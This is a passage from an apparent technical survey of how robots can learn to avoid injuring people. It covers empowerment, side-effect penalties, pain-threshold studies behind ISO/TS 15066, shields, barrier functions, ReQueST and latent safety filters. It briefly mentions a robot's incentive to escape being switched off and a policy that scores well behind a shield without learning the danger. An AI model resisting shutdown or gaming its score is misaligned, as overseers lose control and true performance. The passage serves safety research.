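Some researchers have looked for a substitute that requires neither examples of injuries nor a definition of harm. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent can affect what it will later perceive. They treat the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and its later sensor readings as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

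E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's next few actions, and S′ is its sensor readings afterwards. I(A; S′) is the mutual information, or how many bits of information the readings give about the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A man who can reach eight places in his flat within the time considered has 3 bits. If a robot blocks a doorway and leaves him four places, he has 2 bits. If he breaks his hip and can't move, he has 0.

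The robot chooses its actions to keep the *human's* empowerment high, as a stand-in for the First Law. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The robot moves into the beam so that the person can pass. In a computer game, a companion character controlled in a similar way kills enemies that are about to shoot the player. Neither the robot nor the companion needed a penalty for injury. But the robot does need a model that predicts what people can do and what would stop them, and that model has to include knowledge about arrows or hot tea.

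With a good model, a robot of this kind would catch the falling man. It would have little reason to catch him gently, because a bruised arm can do almost everything that an unbruised one can. Pain lowers empowerment only if it limits what he can do or perceive, so the robot would also underrate the scald, which may hurt badly but leave him able to move about.

The pills take effect too late for empowerment to capture, because it covers only a fixed number of future steps. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a robot chooses among five actions each second, there are about 10⁴² possible sequences in one minute, so even with approximations it could not easily look hours ahead. Salge and Polani acknowledge that a short horizon also misses the later benefits of things that are unpleasant now. A robot that looked only one hour ahead would have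 reason to stop the hip operation, because a man under anaesthetic has no empowerment.

Raising one person's empowerment can also lower another's. When the robot gives the man his wife's pills, for example, she no longer has them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can disempower a bystander even in a very simple simulation.

### Penalties for side effects

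A designer can also penalise the robot for changing the world more than its task requires, without listing which changes are bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state to compare with, d measures how far the actual state s deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty should be large enough to make the robot walk around a vase, but not so large that it refuses to break eggs for an omelette.

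If the baseline is the world as the robot first found it, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one simulated restaurant, the robot takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may undo the good it has done. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts it back to be broken because the vase would have broken without the robot. A robot rewarded for catching the old man could have the same reason to drop him afterwards, if the penalty treats his standing up as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing for only that step.

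To measure the deviation, they use *relative reachability*, the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states z, and R(s; z) is how easily the robot can get from s to z. This captures permanent damage, but it doesn't rank damage by how much it matters to people. Imagine a house with only two facts in it, whether a cup is whole or broken and whether a man is alive or dead. There are four possible states. Breaking the cup puts two of them out of reach for good, and so does killing the man, so the penalty is ½ for both. A bruise heals, so its penalty is close to 0. The designer could give some states more weight, but would then be supplying the missing concept of harm by hand.

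Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals, even randomly generated ones. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, the reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ is how much reward the robot could still collect if it pursued goal i from then on, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. They tested it in small grid worlds, including one where the robot should reach its goal without bumping into a person who walks back and forth. As few as five random goals were enough to make it avoid side effects that nobody had specified. However, it learned to estimate the Qᵢ partly through 4,000 episodes of random exploration, when it could bump into the simulated person freely. The method is still in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism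 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on it.

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so that the robot has no incentive to escape being switched off. But it also penalises the robot for stopping the man from falling, because keeping him on his feet preserves things the robot could later do with him, such as walking him to the kitchen. In another of the grid worlds, a pallet is moving towards a person and the robot is supposed not to interfere. A robot that has learned to leave events alone may act correctly there but wrongly let the man fall.

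Neither penalty reliably handles the tea or the pills. Handing the man a hot cup changes very little, so the penalty is small unless the robot predicts that he will spill it. Krakovna and colleagues can include delayed effects by predicting what would happen after each action, but the man's pills and his wife's receive different penalties only if the robot's model already predicts what the wrong medicine does to him.

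## Injury limits measured beforehand and built in

A robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error how hard it may press on a forearm if somebody has already measured the limit. Experimenters can strike or squeeze volunteers who agree to a little pain, or use animal tissue instead. Engineers can then build the resulting limits into every robot before it touches a person. The tests still cause some injuries, but these are small, and the volunteers have agreed to them.

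### Pain with permission

Borut Povše, an engineer in Slovenia, said that even "robots designed to Asimov's laws can collide with people" (UPI, 2010), and he wanted to make sure that such collisions would not be too powerful. In *Trk robota s človekom*, Povše, Koritnik and colleagues (2010) had a small industrial robot hit people on the forearm. They first tested a team member, Povše himself according to TechNewsWorld, and gradually made the blows harder. A flat tool moving at up to 2 metres per second caused him no significant pain, and a straight-edged tool caused mild pain. They judged a pointed tool too dangerous to try on volunteers.

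Five men aged 25 to 60 then took part, with the approval of a medical ethics committee. The robot struck each of them halfway between the wrist and the elbow. It was always braking as it hit, because a blow at constant speed would have been too dangerous. The experimenters combined five rates of braking with three stopping points, 10, 20 and 30 millimetres below the skin's surface, which gave 15 different blows with each tool, delivered in random order. After each blow, the man moved a slider between 0 (no pain) and 100 (unbearable pain).

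Povše and colleagues compared the ratings with the *energy density* of the blow, which is the energy that the soft tissue absorbs, divided by the area of contact:

e = (1/A) ∫ F ds

F is the force, s is the position of the tool as it pushes into the arm, and A is the contact area, measured from the print that an inked tool left on the skin. The hardest blow with the flat tool reached 0.09 joules per square centimetre, and the highest pain rating for that tool was 30, which counts as mild. For the edged tool, the figures were 0.375 and 44, which counts as moderate. Pain tended to rise with energy density, but the rank correlation was 0.67 for the edged tool and only 0.31 for the flat one, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

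Earlier work at the German Aerospace Center had put the threshold for soft-tissue damage at 2.52 joules per square centimetre, nearly seven times the energy density of the hardest blow in Ljubljana. Povše and colleagues concluded that a blow near that threshold would hurt badly, so a robot that avoids causing much pain should also avoid damaging tissue. The conclusion is plausible for the forearm of a healthy man, but it extrapolates a long way from five men, and pain and injury have no fixed relation to each other.

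Researchers can't ask volunteers to be cut, so Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues (2012), in *On Making Robots Understand Safety*, used pig tissue, since pig skin has properties similar to those of human skin. They struck it with objects of different masses and shapes at different speeds, and doctors examined the damage. From the results they could derive, for each shape and mass, the highest speed that keeps the injury below a chosen level.

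The controller uses this knowledge while the robot moves. It calculates how much mass the arm would bring to a collision in its current direction, looks up the shape of the part that would hit first, and slows the arm if it exceeds the speed permitted for that mass and shape. A robot that has never cut anyone can therefore move its padded elbow faster than a screwdriver in its hand. Dead tissue is an imperfect substitute for living tissue, since it has no circulation to produce a normal bruise and tests on it can't measure pain.

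### A map of the body

The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that work alongside people. It lists limits for 29 places on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that unintended contact must not cause stress beyond the onset of pain, and that even slight injuries are not allowed. Pain was the practical threshold because nobody had accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries.

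Some of the limits came from a study at the University of Mainz. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) paid for the study and summarises it in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers, at 29 places on the body in three rounds. A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the skin with steadily increasing force until the volunteer pressed a button to report pain, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

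Ten of the volunteers developed very small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, with 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. A robot that had to learn 29 limits by squeezing people would be very unlikely to cause so little injury. The method causes little injury because the force approaches the threshold from below and the person can stop it, whereas a robot that tries grips at random may start with one that breaks a bone.

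The volunteers' pain thresholds differed widely. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams), but a tenth of the volunteers reported pain at 9 newtons or less, and another tenth only at 26 or more. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons and the corresponding figures were 35 and 102. Men and metalworkers tolerated more pressure. Age made little difference, though nobody in the study was older than 66.

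TS 15066 turns this spread into a single limit for each place on the body. Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration* that the limit is the third quartile, the value that three quarters of the volunteers' thresholds do not exceed. A person feels pain once the force passes their own threshold, so at the limit about three quarters of the volunteers would already feel at least slight pain.

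The Mainz pressures also apply only when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. According to Behrens and Pliske, most of the other values in TS 15066 were provisional because the committee had no complete set of reliable measurements when it published them. Between 2015 and 2019, a team at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg did three more studies, which included tests of sudden impacts, to fill the gaps.

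In the impact tests, the team swung a pendulum carrying a weight of about 6 or 16 kilograms into the volunteer, who wore a sleep mask and headphones playing nature sounds to avoid tensing up before the blow. The supervisor released the pendulum from slightly higher each time until the volunteer said "stop" at the first slight pain. Doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscles because a blow there could affect nearby nerves and make the person faint and fall. The team instead estimated the neck limit by adding a tenth to the limit for the chewing muscle.

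Fraunhofer repeated the Mainz clamping test with the same kind of machine on a control group of 11 people and found a pressure limit of 30 newtons per square centimetre for the chewing muscle, compared with 110 in the Mainz data. The forces in the two studies were much closer than the pressures, which suggests that the two teams measured or processed pressure differently. Behrens and Pliske recommend their own lower limits and mention a South Korean study with similar results. Eleven people is a small sample, but a designer choosing between the two sets of limits before building a home robot has good reason to use the lower one.

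### From a limit to a speed

In a collision, most of the force arises before the robot has time to respond. Reflexes modelled on pain can pull the arm back afterwards, but the robot must already be moving slowly enough to keep the first blow below the limit. TS 15066 contains a formula that converts a force limit into a speed limit. According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), the formula assumes that the body part behaves like a spring and that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing that spring.

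A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has stored an energy of F²/2k. When a robot and a body part approach each other at speed v, the energy available for the collision is ½μv², where μ is the *reduced mass* of the pair:

1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part, m_R is the effective mass of the robot, and μ is always smaller than either. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

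v = F / √(μk)

Suppose a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms might bump into the old man's chest. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the values from the specification, which are a force of 140 newtons for steady pressure, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. For a brief impact, the specification doubles the permitted force to 280 newtons. The reduced mass is 8 kilograms, and 25 newtons per millimetre is 25,000 newtons per metre, so

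v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second

This is about half walking pace. The collision energy is then about 1.6 joules, as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar gains by falling 16 centimetres.

A lighter arm may move faster. A heavier one must move more slowly, but the formula never sets the limit below 0.28 metres per second, because the reduced mass never exceeds the 40 kilograms of the chest. Allowing a robot of any weight to run into the man at that speed makes sense only if his body is free to move away. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that TS 15066 does not explicitly consider a person who is clamped in place.

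This matters for an old man who spends much of the day in an armchair. If his back is against something solid, his chest cannot recoil, and the reduced mass equals the robot's full mass. Under the steady-pressure limit of 140 newtons, the 10-kilogram arm may then move at up to 0.28 metres per second. A 60-kilogram robot walking into him may move at only 0.11 metres per second, and heavier robots must move more slowly still.

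The result is just as sensitive to the pain data. In the Fraunhofer tests, 20 people took blunt blows to the breastbone from both pendulum weights. The 39 pain thresholds ranged from 15 to 240 newtons, with a median of 68. The third quartile, after rounding, was 110 newtons, far below 280. Using 110 newtons as the limit lowers the permitted speed for the 10-kilogram arm from 0.63 to 0.25 metres per second. For the chest muscle, the team found a limit of 120 newtons, but from only 19 measurements.

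Padding the arm, by contrast, allows it to move faster. If the arm has a soft skin as stiff as the chest, the two together are half as stiff as the chest alone, and the permitted speed rises by a factor of √2, to 0.89 metres per second with the original limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared such calculations with measured collisions of two industrial arms. When the arms were covered with a protective skin, a version of the formula that included the skin's softness was more accurate overall than the original.

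### The 2025 revision

In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the additions include safety requirements for robots in collaborative applications. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of the standard, has sections on limiting power and force and on checking those limits, but the contact limits themselves are in an annex marked "informative", so they are guidance rather than requirements.

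*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". It now applies "collaborative" to what a robot does in a particular workplace, because the same arm can be harmless when it hands over a sponge and dangerous when it holds a blade. The new edition also introduces a category of weak robots, called Class I. Their moving parts may weigh at most 10 kilograms, and they cannot move faster than 0.25 metres per second or press with more than 50 newtons. These must be limits of the machine itself, without any help from software.

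It is almost safe to let a Class I robot try everything it can do. Ferraro and colleagues write that 50 newtons is below the pain limits for every part of the body in the Mainz study, but half the people in that study reported pain at the chewing muscle at 15 newtons or less. A Class I robot is also too weak to be much use to a man who needs help getting out of a chair.

The United States has adopted the new edition of ISO 10218 as R15.06-2025, and Canada was preparing to adopt it too, according to *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025). In Europe, manufacturers can use the new edition to show compliance with the machinery directive only after the EU's Official Journal cites it, according to the edition from the Slovak standards office (Úrad pre normalizáciu, metrológiu a skúšobníctvo Slovenskej republiky, 2025). ISO 10218 is for industrial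 settings, and a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots.

### Keeping a learning robot inside the limits

A separate mechanism can check or restrict each of a learning robot's actions before the motors carry it out. A list of limits alone doesn't stop the robot from trying a grip that exceeds them, and a penalty would teach it only after it had tried the grip.

One such mechanism is a *shield*, which Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced for reinforcement learning in 2018. Before training, a program works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks every state in which no action is sure to keep the robot out of an unsafe state at the next step. It then treats the marked states as unsafe too, and repeats the process until it finds no more. In every state that remains, the robot has at least one action that keeps it within the remaining states. During training,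 the shield replaces any action proposed by the policy that would take the robot outside these safe states.

Working backwards is necessary because a robot cannot slow down instantly. Suppose its arm is moving towards the man's chest at 1 metre per second, the limit on contact is 0.63, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

(1² − 0.63²) / (2 × 5) ≈ 0.06 metres

to slow down enough. A shield that waited until the hand was 3 centimetres away would be too late, so the fast approach has to count as unsafe from 6 centimetres onwards, and earlier if the man might lean forward.

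The policy may score well behind the shield without ever learning to avoid the danger, like the Pong agent that kept attempting blocked moves. The shield should therefore stay in place after training.

Working backwards through every situation becomes impractical for an arm with seven joints that move continuously. A *control barrier function* replaces the search with a formula. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The robot may then use only actions u for which

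ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

where ḣ is how fast h changes under that action and α is a positive number the designer chooses. Far from the limit, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach, and at the limit h may no longer fall at all. If the inequality holds at every moment, h can shrink at most exponentially towards zero and never becomes negative. When the policy proposes an action that breaks the inequality, a small optimisation program finds the closest action that satisfies it.

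Suppose the robot has to keep its hand at least 10 centimetres from the man's face, so h is the distance in metres minus 0.1, and α is 2 per second. The hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 60 centimetres away, and at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 20 centimetres away. If the man leans towards the hand at 0.5 metres per second when it is 20 centimetres away, the inequality requires the hand to retreat at 0.3 metres per second or more. The robot can do this only if it can predict how fast he is moving.

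Shields and barrier functions correct the policy after it has made a bad choice. ATACOM, which Puze Liu, Davide Tateo and colleagues presented in 2021, changes the choices themselves. The name stands for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". Take the same rule about the face, with d for the distance in metres. The method introduces an extra variable s, which may not be negative, and turns the rule into an equation:

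d − 0.1 − s = 0

The joint angles and s together describe a point in a larger space, and the points that satisfy the equation form a surface in it, the *constraint manifold*. At each moment, the method calculates which directions run along this surface and lets the policy choose only from those. Movement towards the face slows as s approaches zero, and a correction term brings the robot back if small errors carry it off the surface. The policy can even choose at random, because every available choice keeps to the rule. The method has been used to train an arm to play air hockey, where it had to keep its mallet at table height.

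All three methods require a lot of knowledge about the world. A shield needs a model of which situations can follow which, including anything the man might do. A barrier function needs equations for how the robot moves and how each action changes h. ATACOM needs a differentiable formula for the limit and motors that follow its commands accurately. If the cameras miss the man's hand behind the teapot, each method will treat the space as empty. Someone also has to supply the limit, because none of the methods can determine that 280 newtons hurts.

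### Outside the laboratory

The approach works well for the grip. Behrens and Pliske give 100 newtons as the limit for a blunt object that clamps the forearm muscle. The Figure 03's fingertips can detect a force several thousand times smaller, so a robot with such fingertips can easily tell when it is nearing the limit. A shield can cap the robot's grip while it practises helping people up, so it never needs to bruise anyone to learn where the cap should be.

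But these limits are for unintended contact. If the old man falls and the robot catches him by the forearm, the contact is deliberate. Suppose its hand presses on each side of his arm with 100 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Friction can then support about 100 newtons, but a man of 70 kilograms weighs nearly 700. His arm would slip through the robot's fingers even though the robot kept to its limit. A designer who allowed a stronger grip in an emergency would again have to weigh bruises against a prevented fall.

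Force limits don't prevent burns from the tea, because a robot can hand over a scalding cup gently. An engineer could add a temperature limit and have a shield enforce it, if the robot can measure the temperature. 1X's initial block on cooking by its NEO home robot avoids the need for that measurement and prevents many burns, but it also prevents NEO from learning to cook.

The pills are harder still, because no physical quantity distinguishes the right box from the wrong one. Developers can easily write a rule that nobody may receive another person's medicine, either for a shield or for a language model. But the robot can follow the rule only if it recognises whose pills it is holding and who is asking for them.

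Even for the grip, the measurements may not fit the person. The Fraunhofer team rejected volunteers above working age, and its doctors accepted only people without conditions that might put them at risk. DGUV warns that the Mainz thresholds cannot readily be applied to sick people. An old man with brittle bones and thin skin would not have qualified for the experiments used to decide how hard a robot may press on him. If he has also lost some feeling in his arm, he may be injured before he feels any pain, so a limit based on pain may not protect him.

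Children are also missing from the data, and the speed formula can set a higher limit for them than for adults. If an engineer lowers the chest's effective mass from 40 to 10 kilograms to represent a child but leaves the other values unchanged, the permitted speed rises from 0.63 to 0.79 metres per second. To correct this, the engineer would need separate values for the force a child can tolerate and the stiffness of a child's chest. Few ethics committees would approve pendulum impact tests to measure a child's pain threshold.

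### When stopping is dangerous

Almost every safety system for industrial robots relies on the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. If a sensor fails or somebody steps too close, the controller brakes the arm and can cut its power, and the brakes hold the arm in place. A shield usually relies on the same assumption, since braking is its fallback when the policy outputs a dangerous action.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If a stop cuts their power, the robot falls, and it may fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, which is light for a humanoid of its height. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 150 joules, while the TS 15066 limit for the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. Much of the fall's energy would go into the floor and the robot's own body, but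 the collision would exceed the limit if little more than 1% of it went into the person's chest.

Makers can reduce the danger with lighter bodies and soft coverings, and NEO has both. When the robot detects a fault, it can also stop its arms while its legs keep balancing, or lower itself to the floor, if enough of its motors and sensors still work. If it is already falling, it can try to fall away from people. None of this helps much if the man is leaning on the robot when the fault occurs. He loses his support if the robot sits down, and if it freezes, it may topple over with him.

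This is a particular problem for a shield, which needs at least one safe action in every situation it permits. If a motor might fail at any moment, a robot standing next to the man may not have one. A strict shield would have to keep the robot far enough from the man that it couldn't fall on him, and then it couldn't help him up. The designer therefore has to accept some probability that the robot will fall and work to make it very small, which requires evidence about how often motors, sensors and software fail.

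In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that stay upright only through active control. Because it is a workplace standard, it would not cover a humanoid that helps an old man out of his chair at home.

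## Injuring no one in simulation and imagination

A robot can crush a simulated forearm thousands of times without hurting anyone. Shields and barrier functions stop a robot at limits that engineers already know. In a simulator, the robot can go past those limits and collect examples of injury that it couldn't safely collect in a home.

To teach a robot about injury, a simulator has to calculate physical effects, such as how hard a robot's fingers press on a person's arm. Something also has to determine whether those effects amount to an injury, and ordinary robot simulators leave that out. MuJoCo, which many robotics researchers use, represents the world as bodies connected by joints. Every few milliseconds of simulated time, it calculates which bodies touch, how hard they push on each other and where they go next. If a simulated hand squeezes a simulated forearm with 400 newtons, the output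 is a force of 400 newtons, just as it would be for a table leg.

The missing label has to come from a person or from an *injury model*, a formula that converts physical quantities into damage. The force limits in TS 15066 are a very simple injury model. Car makers use a more elaborate one for the head, the head injury criterion:

HIC = max (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a dt ]²·⁵

Here a is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, the integral runs from t₁ to t₂, and the maximum is over all intervals of up to 15 milliseconds. American crash rules allow a score of up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man. A head that accelerates at 80 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 860 and fails.

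If a robot's arm accelerates the old man's head at 10 g for the same time, the score is only about 5. But a head weighs roughly 4.5 kilograms, so the blow requires a force of about 440 newtons and would hurt a lot. The criterion wasn't designed to measure bruises, so a robot that learned from it alone would treat such blows as harmless.

Burns need a different formula. In the 1940s, Alan Moritz and Frederick Henriques burned pigs and a few human volunteers under controlled conditions, and Henriques fitted the results with

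Ω = ∫ A e^(−E/RT) dt

where T is the absolute temperature of the skin, R is the gas constant, and A and E are constants. When Ω reaches 1, the outer layer of the skin is dead. Skin held at 50 °C takes more than ten minutes to get there, and at 60 °C it takes about a second. A simulator that tracks heat could therefore label a spilled cup of tea as a burn without scalding anyone. Most robot simulators don't track heat.

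### Simulated bodies

The most detailed simulated bodies come from the car industry. Toyota's Total Human Model for Safety divides a body into nearly two million small pieces of bone, ligament, muscle and organ, and calculates how each one deforms. It predicts a broken rib by comparing the strain in the bone with the strain at which real bone breaks. Developers check such models against experiments on donated bodies. The detail makes the models slow. A crash that lasts a tenth of a second can take hours to compute, so a robot can't practise millions of grips on such a model.

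Simulators for care robots leave out most of this detail to run faster. In Assistive Gym, which Zackory Erickson and colleagues at Georgia Tech released in 2019, robots practise feeding, washing and dressing a simulated person and scratching their itches. The person's body is made of rigid segments with realistic joint limits, and can have a tremor or weak muscles. The robot loses points for pressing too hard or spilling food. Because the rigid body can't bruise, those penalties are the designers' estimate of what people mind.

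Neither kind of simulated body represents the old man well. An engineer can thin the bones of a crash model to match his age, but needs to know how thin his are. A rigid body can represent his fall, but not what the robot's fingers do to the skin of his arm. Neither includes the chemistry that would make his wife's pills dangerous to him, so taking pills from the wrong box does him no harm in either simulator.

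### Questions about invented behaviour

If no formula exists for the harm, a person can watch the simulated event and judge it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method based on this idea, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). ReQueST also replaces the hand-built simulator with a learned world model. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who worked on the method, had helped to write the 2018 demand that agents learn about unsafe states without visiting them.

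The system first trains the world model on recordings of an agent moving around. For any sequence τ of states and actions, the model then gives a likelihood p(τ), found by multiplying the probability of the starting state by the probability of each step that follows. ReQueST invents a behaviour by searching for the sequence that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful it would be to have a person judge the behaviour, and λ sets how closely the behaviour must keep to what the world model considers likely. J comes in four versions, which look for

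- behaviour whose reward is most uncertain, such as a grip near the border between firm and painful
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, in case the prediction is wrong
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect unsafe examples
- behaviour unlike anything the person has judged so far.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model is an *ensemble* of four neural networks that train on the same labels from different random starting points. Averaging their outputs gives a probability for each label, and the predicted reward is

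R̂ = Σ p(c) · R_c

where c runs over the three labels and R_c is a fixed reward for each. In one experiment, R_c was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with a 20% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe would then score 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the agent would avoid it. The more the four networks disagree, the more uncertain the reward.

The system keeps retraining the networks on new labels and generating more behaviours until the person is satisfied with the predictions. The agent does not act until then. It uses the world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

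In the best-known result, a dot moves around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The dot started at the lower left during training and close to the trap during the test. After training, ReQueST's reward model classified all the unsafe states as unsafe, although the dot had visited none of them, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods were limited to feedback on places the dot had reached. They classified none of the unsafe states correctly, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's agent still didn't always reach the goal. Its success rate fluctuated between about 60% and 80%, according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019).

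This was an important demonstration in 2019, but an easy case. A program with access to the true rewards gave the labels in place of a person. Reddy and colleagues wrote the world model for this task by hand, as a rule that adds the dot's velocity to its position. They also set λ to 0, so the system could request labels for a jump from the start to any point in the square, however unlikely. Such requests can soon cover a small square, but they can't cover everything that might happen in a kitchen.

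In a car-racing video game, the system learned its world model from images. It worked best there when every invented behaviour had to follow the model's predictions exactly, because people would find unrealistic images hard to judge. This creates a difficulty for home robots, because invented scenes that stay close to the recordings may leave out dangers that nobody recorded, while the person judging them may not be able to tell what is going on in scenes that stray far from the recordings.

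### Where the world model gets its data

Making the recordings may itself injure someone. For simplicity, Reddy and colleagues recorded an agent moving at random, which does no harm in the racing game. But a robot that moved at random near an old man to learn how bodies respond would hurt him before it asked its first question. ReQueST would then have only moved the danger to an earlier stage.

Reddy and colleagues give two answers. The first is that the same world model can serve any number of later tasks, so there are fewer injuries per task. This reduces the total number of injuries, but it doesn't help the people who are still injured. The better answer is to train the world model on safe demonstrations by experts and records of past failures.

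In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested learning from safe recordings made by real people. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena, viewed in first person, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering it around, with instructions to explore widely but stay safe. A neural network learned from these recordings to predict the next images. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching short clips generated by the network and using a mouse to draw a curve under each one, rating how well the agent was doing at each moment from −1 to 1. They drew negative values when the agent came close to the edge.

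The agent chose its movements by imagining 128 random sequences of actions and following the best one for a while. It collected two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learner collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were mistakes by contractors. A delay in the interface also gave the contractors mild motion sickness.

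Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new feedback. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. So the method can work even when the world model has never seen the accident, because people can see the agent approaching the edge and mark that as bad without seeing the fall.

This would work reasonably well for the forearm, because a grip tightens gradually and the man winces before anything breaks, but less well for the tea. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping the lesson carries over. Similarly, a robot could learn about spills with cold water, although somebody would still have to tell it that hot water is worse.

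Contractors could not have told from these clips whether a robot was giving someone the wrong pills. Each clip covered 50 steps, which is less than a second, and the images were 96 pixels wide, so a contractor would see only a robot handing over a box. Even a longer clip with a legible label would help only if the contractor knew who needed which medicine.

Rahtz and colleagues also hoped to test the finished agent inside its own world model before letting it act, but found the model too inaccurate. Video models have improved a great deal since then.

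### Filters inside a world model

Since 2025, researchers have used learned world models to check a robot's actions while it works. Such a check is a *latent safety filter*. An encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings into a short list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and the world model predicts how z will change after each action. A classifier ℓ(z), which developers train on labelled recordings, is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The filter then computes a safety value:

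V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z′ is the next latent state and the inner maximum is over the robot's possible actions. V is the lowest safety score the robot will have to pass through even if it does everything right from now on. Suppose a full cup is tilting in the robot's hand. The tea is still in the cup, so ℓ is 0.6, but the best available movement leads to a state with a value of −0.3. V is then −0.3, and it is already too late. Like a shield, the filter has to step in earlier, while some action still keeps V positive. If the policy's action would bring V too close to zero, a backup policy takes over.

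Unlike a shield, a latent filter learns its model from images, so it can cover events that are hard to write down as equations, such as a spill. But it also has every flaw of the learned model, including those of the encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, in which case the filter treats them alike. For example, if the encoder drops the name on a pill box, which takes up little of the image, the filter can't distinguish the man's pills from his wife's. Of the three designs compared, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels caused the least overlap between safe and unsafe states and blocked the fewest safe actions, though it still needs labelled examples that show the difference.

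A world model may also be unable to represent a danger that its recordings don't contain. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car and a forbidden zone that the car never enters in the training data. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into the zone, the imagined car jumps to a safe place outside it, so the safety filter that checks these predictions approves the action. Similarly, if a robot has seen many people drink tea and none drop it, its model might predict that a tipping cup ends up upright on the table.

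Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as dangerous. Several neural networks, trained on the same recordings, each predict a probability distribution for the next latent state, and their disagreement is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network gives a dropped spoon an equal chance of bouncing left or right, the outcome is random but the networks agree, and u is 0. If one network is sure that the cup falls and another is sure that it stands, u is large, because the recordings never settled the matter. The filter counts a state as a failure if ℓ is negative or if u exceeds a threshold, which Seo and colleagues set so that familiar recordings rarely cross it.

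For the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures, yet the filter identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. But raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%.

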